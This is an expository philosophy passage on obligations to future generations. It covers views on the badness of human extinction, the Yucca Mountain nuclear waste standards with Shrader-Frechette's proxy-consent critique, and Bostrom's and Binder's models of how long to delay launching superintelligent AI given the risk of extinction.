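Parfit asked readers to compare a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion, the second war kills 80 million more people. Parfit thought the loss of this last 1% was far greater than the loss of the first 99%, because it would also end everything humanity might have become. A contractualist who counts only individual complaints can't agree, since none of the 80 million has a stronger complaint than the people killed in the first war.

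Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to care whether humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value") and that the right response is to sustain it. Similarly, people who love a language want it to survive, but they needn't want as many speakers as possible. This second reason doesn't rest on any individual's complaint, so it lies outside contractualism. A contractualist can still accept it, because Scanlon intended his theory to cover only what people owe to one another.

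Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that both Frick and Finneron-Burns dismiss possible people too quickly. They draw on Parfit's late idea that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Possible people might then have some claim to be born, though weaker than the claims of people who already exist. But if nobody creates them, there is no one who has the claim.

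In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views on human extinction into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example if it involves suffering and early death. Further-loss views also count the loss of what would have come afterwards, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. People who share a further-loss view can still disagree about what the loss consists of. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less on why.

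The choice between these views can matter more than any estimate of the danger. If only people alive today count, a yearly chance of 1 in 80 million that the laboratory kills everyone costs 1 billion dollars a year, as before. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would also prevent 100 trillion births. Counting each of these as a death today would add 12.5 trillion dollars a year to the cost. With a 3% discount rate, those births count as much as about 3.3 billion deaths today, which adds about 400 million dollars a year.

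The objections of people alive today are enough to show that most ways of risking extinction are wrong, and they don't depend on any theory about people who might never exist. But they give no reason to spend more on preventing the death of everyone than on preventing the death of nearly everyone.

### Nuclear waste

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, long after the people who used the electricity have died. The United States planned to bury much of its waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency's final standard for the site, issued in 2008, limits the yearly radiation dose received by a hypothetical person who lives about 18 kilometres away, above the most contaminated groundwater, and drinks two litres of it a day.

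| Time after disposal | Highest permitted dose per year | Approximate yearly risk of fatal cancer at that dose |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 millirem | 1 in 130,000 |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirem | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column assumes that a dose of 100,000 millirem carries a 5% risk of fatal cancer. For comparison, the average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

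The agency's first standard, from 2001, covered only the first 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had advised covering the time when the risk would be highest, which could come much later, and a federal court struck down the cut-off in 2004. The agency then added the looser limit for the remaining 990,000 years, arguing that predictions become much less certain over such periods.

That is a good reason to doubt a forecast of the dose, but a weaker reason to permit a higher one. The standard allows someone born just after the 10,000-year mark to receive nearly seven times as much radiation as someone born just before it. Still, it protects future people far more than ordinary discounting would. If the tighter limit had relaxed steadily over the first 10,000 years, the change would equal a discount rate of about 0.02% a year. At 3% a year, a death in 10,000 years would count for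 less than one part in a trillion trillion trillion of a death today.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette opposed permanent burial at Yucca Mountain in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), partly because future people can't consent to it. In a 2000 article on nuclear waste and duties to future generations, she also examined proxy consent, where one person agrees on behalf of another, as parents do for a small child who needs surgery. A proxy should act in the interest of the person represented, but present people have a conflict of interest because they get the electricity and save money if the repository is cheap. Future people also can't dismiss their proxies or correct their proxies' assumptions about what later generations will want.

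Shrader-Frechette's other concern is equity. Later generations would bear the danger without getting the electricity, though they might benefit indirectly from inherited wealth or a cooler climate. *Risk and Distributive Justice* also discusses how regulators can divide risks fairly between present and future generations. Ferretti proposes treating risk as a burden of cooperation, but this fits the case awkwardly because people in the year 12,000 can't do anything for us in return. Burial also divided the risk unequally among people alive at the time. Nevada has no nuclear power plants, yet Congress overrode its governor's veto of the site in 2002.

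Shrader-Frechette proposed storing nuclear waste for about a century in places where people could monitor and retrieve it, instead of burying it permanently. The next generations would be free to use better methods, but they would also inherit the work and the cost, and governments would have to remain stable enough to guard the waste. Experts at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency defended burial in 1995 because it doesn't rely on people in the distant future to look after the waste.

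A nuclear waste repository that stays open to inspection for some decades before closing seems a reasonable compromise. It gives future people's proxies time to discover mistakes and doesn't require anyone to guard the waste for ever. The waste already exists, so the proxies cannot refuse every option. For waste not yet produced, they could also ask whether to produce it at all. Yucca Mountain has not opened, and in 2010 the US government moved to withdraw its licence application.

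### What waiting costs people now alive

Delaying a technology can protect future people, but those who would have benefited from it may die before it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long existing people should want to wait for superintelligent AI if they considered only their own prospects. He deliberately leaves out future generations and plans to consider them in later work.

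His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 more years to live on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

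so *x* can be as high as 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Since a patient might wait for a better surgeon, he then lets safety research reduce the danger over time. In slightly changed notation, the best delay is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m + s)/(m − n)],

where p is the risk of extinction if the launch happens now and s is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of dying is m before a successful launch and n afterwards. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of eight months. After that, another month of waiting costs more in ordinary deaths than it gains in safety.

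The delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* change with the assumptions. These figures all assume that research reduces the risk by 10% a year:

| How people value the years they gain | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
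| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, but extra years add less to a long life | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Under the last row's assumptions, people who start with a 50% risk would still accept a 21% chance of extinction when the wait ended. Discounting usually works against people in the future, but in the second row it makes people more cautious, because the benefits are centuries of extra life and most of the danger comes early. If life becomes good enough after success, the effect reverses, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

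In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best course is then often to develop the technology quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry than others, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay. But he says the models don't support any particular policy on their own. A badly designed pause could, for example, move the work to military projects or to less careful countries.

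Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. One objection in the paper's online discussion is that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, but people will still quote it in favour of speed. The reply there was that a view that considers only existing people can be worth examining even if it is not correct overall, since it may be one part of a more complex view.

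In the simplest model, the highest acceptable risk stays high even if the medical benefits are doubtful. It would still be 77% if a successful superintelligence had only a 1 in 10 chance of extending life to 1,400 years and otherwise left it at 40. The moral assumptions seem more questionable. The model is based only on average life expectancy, so a technology that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would also be acceptable, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's later models allow less risk to the years people already have, but they still add up gains and losses across people. The comparison with surgery also omits consent, since nobody can launch a superintelligence only for those who want to take the chance.

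The best length of time to delay launching AGI also depends heavily on whether future people are counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of a launch against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. It finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

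Suppose launching a transformative technology today would carry a 20% risk of ending humanity, and that risk falls by 10% with each year of delay. Other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. A planner who cares only about whether humanity survives should wait about 29 years, when the launch risk is just under 1%. Existing people who want to live as long as possible would launch after eight months, at a risk of almost 19%.

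About 170,000 people die every day, so some 1.8 billion would die during those 29 years. Many of them might have lived for centuries if an early launch had gone well. They can reasonably ask why they should give up that chance for people who may never exist. But an early launch would risk the lives of children and of everyone else who would rather wait. Progress in ordinary medicine could reduce this conflict. Bostrom finds that if treatments for ageing arrived before superintelligence, existing people would also have reason to wait longer, and those who discount the future only a little might wait until the risk was very low.
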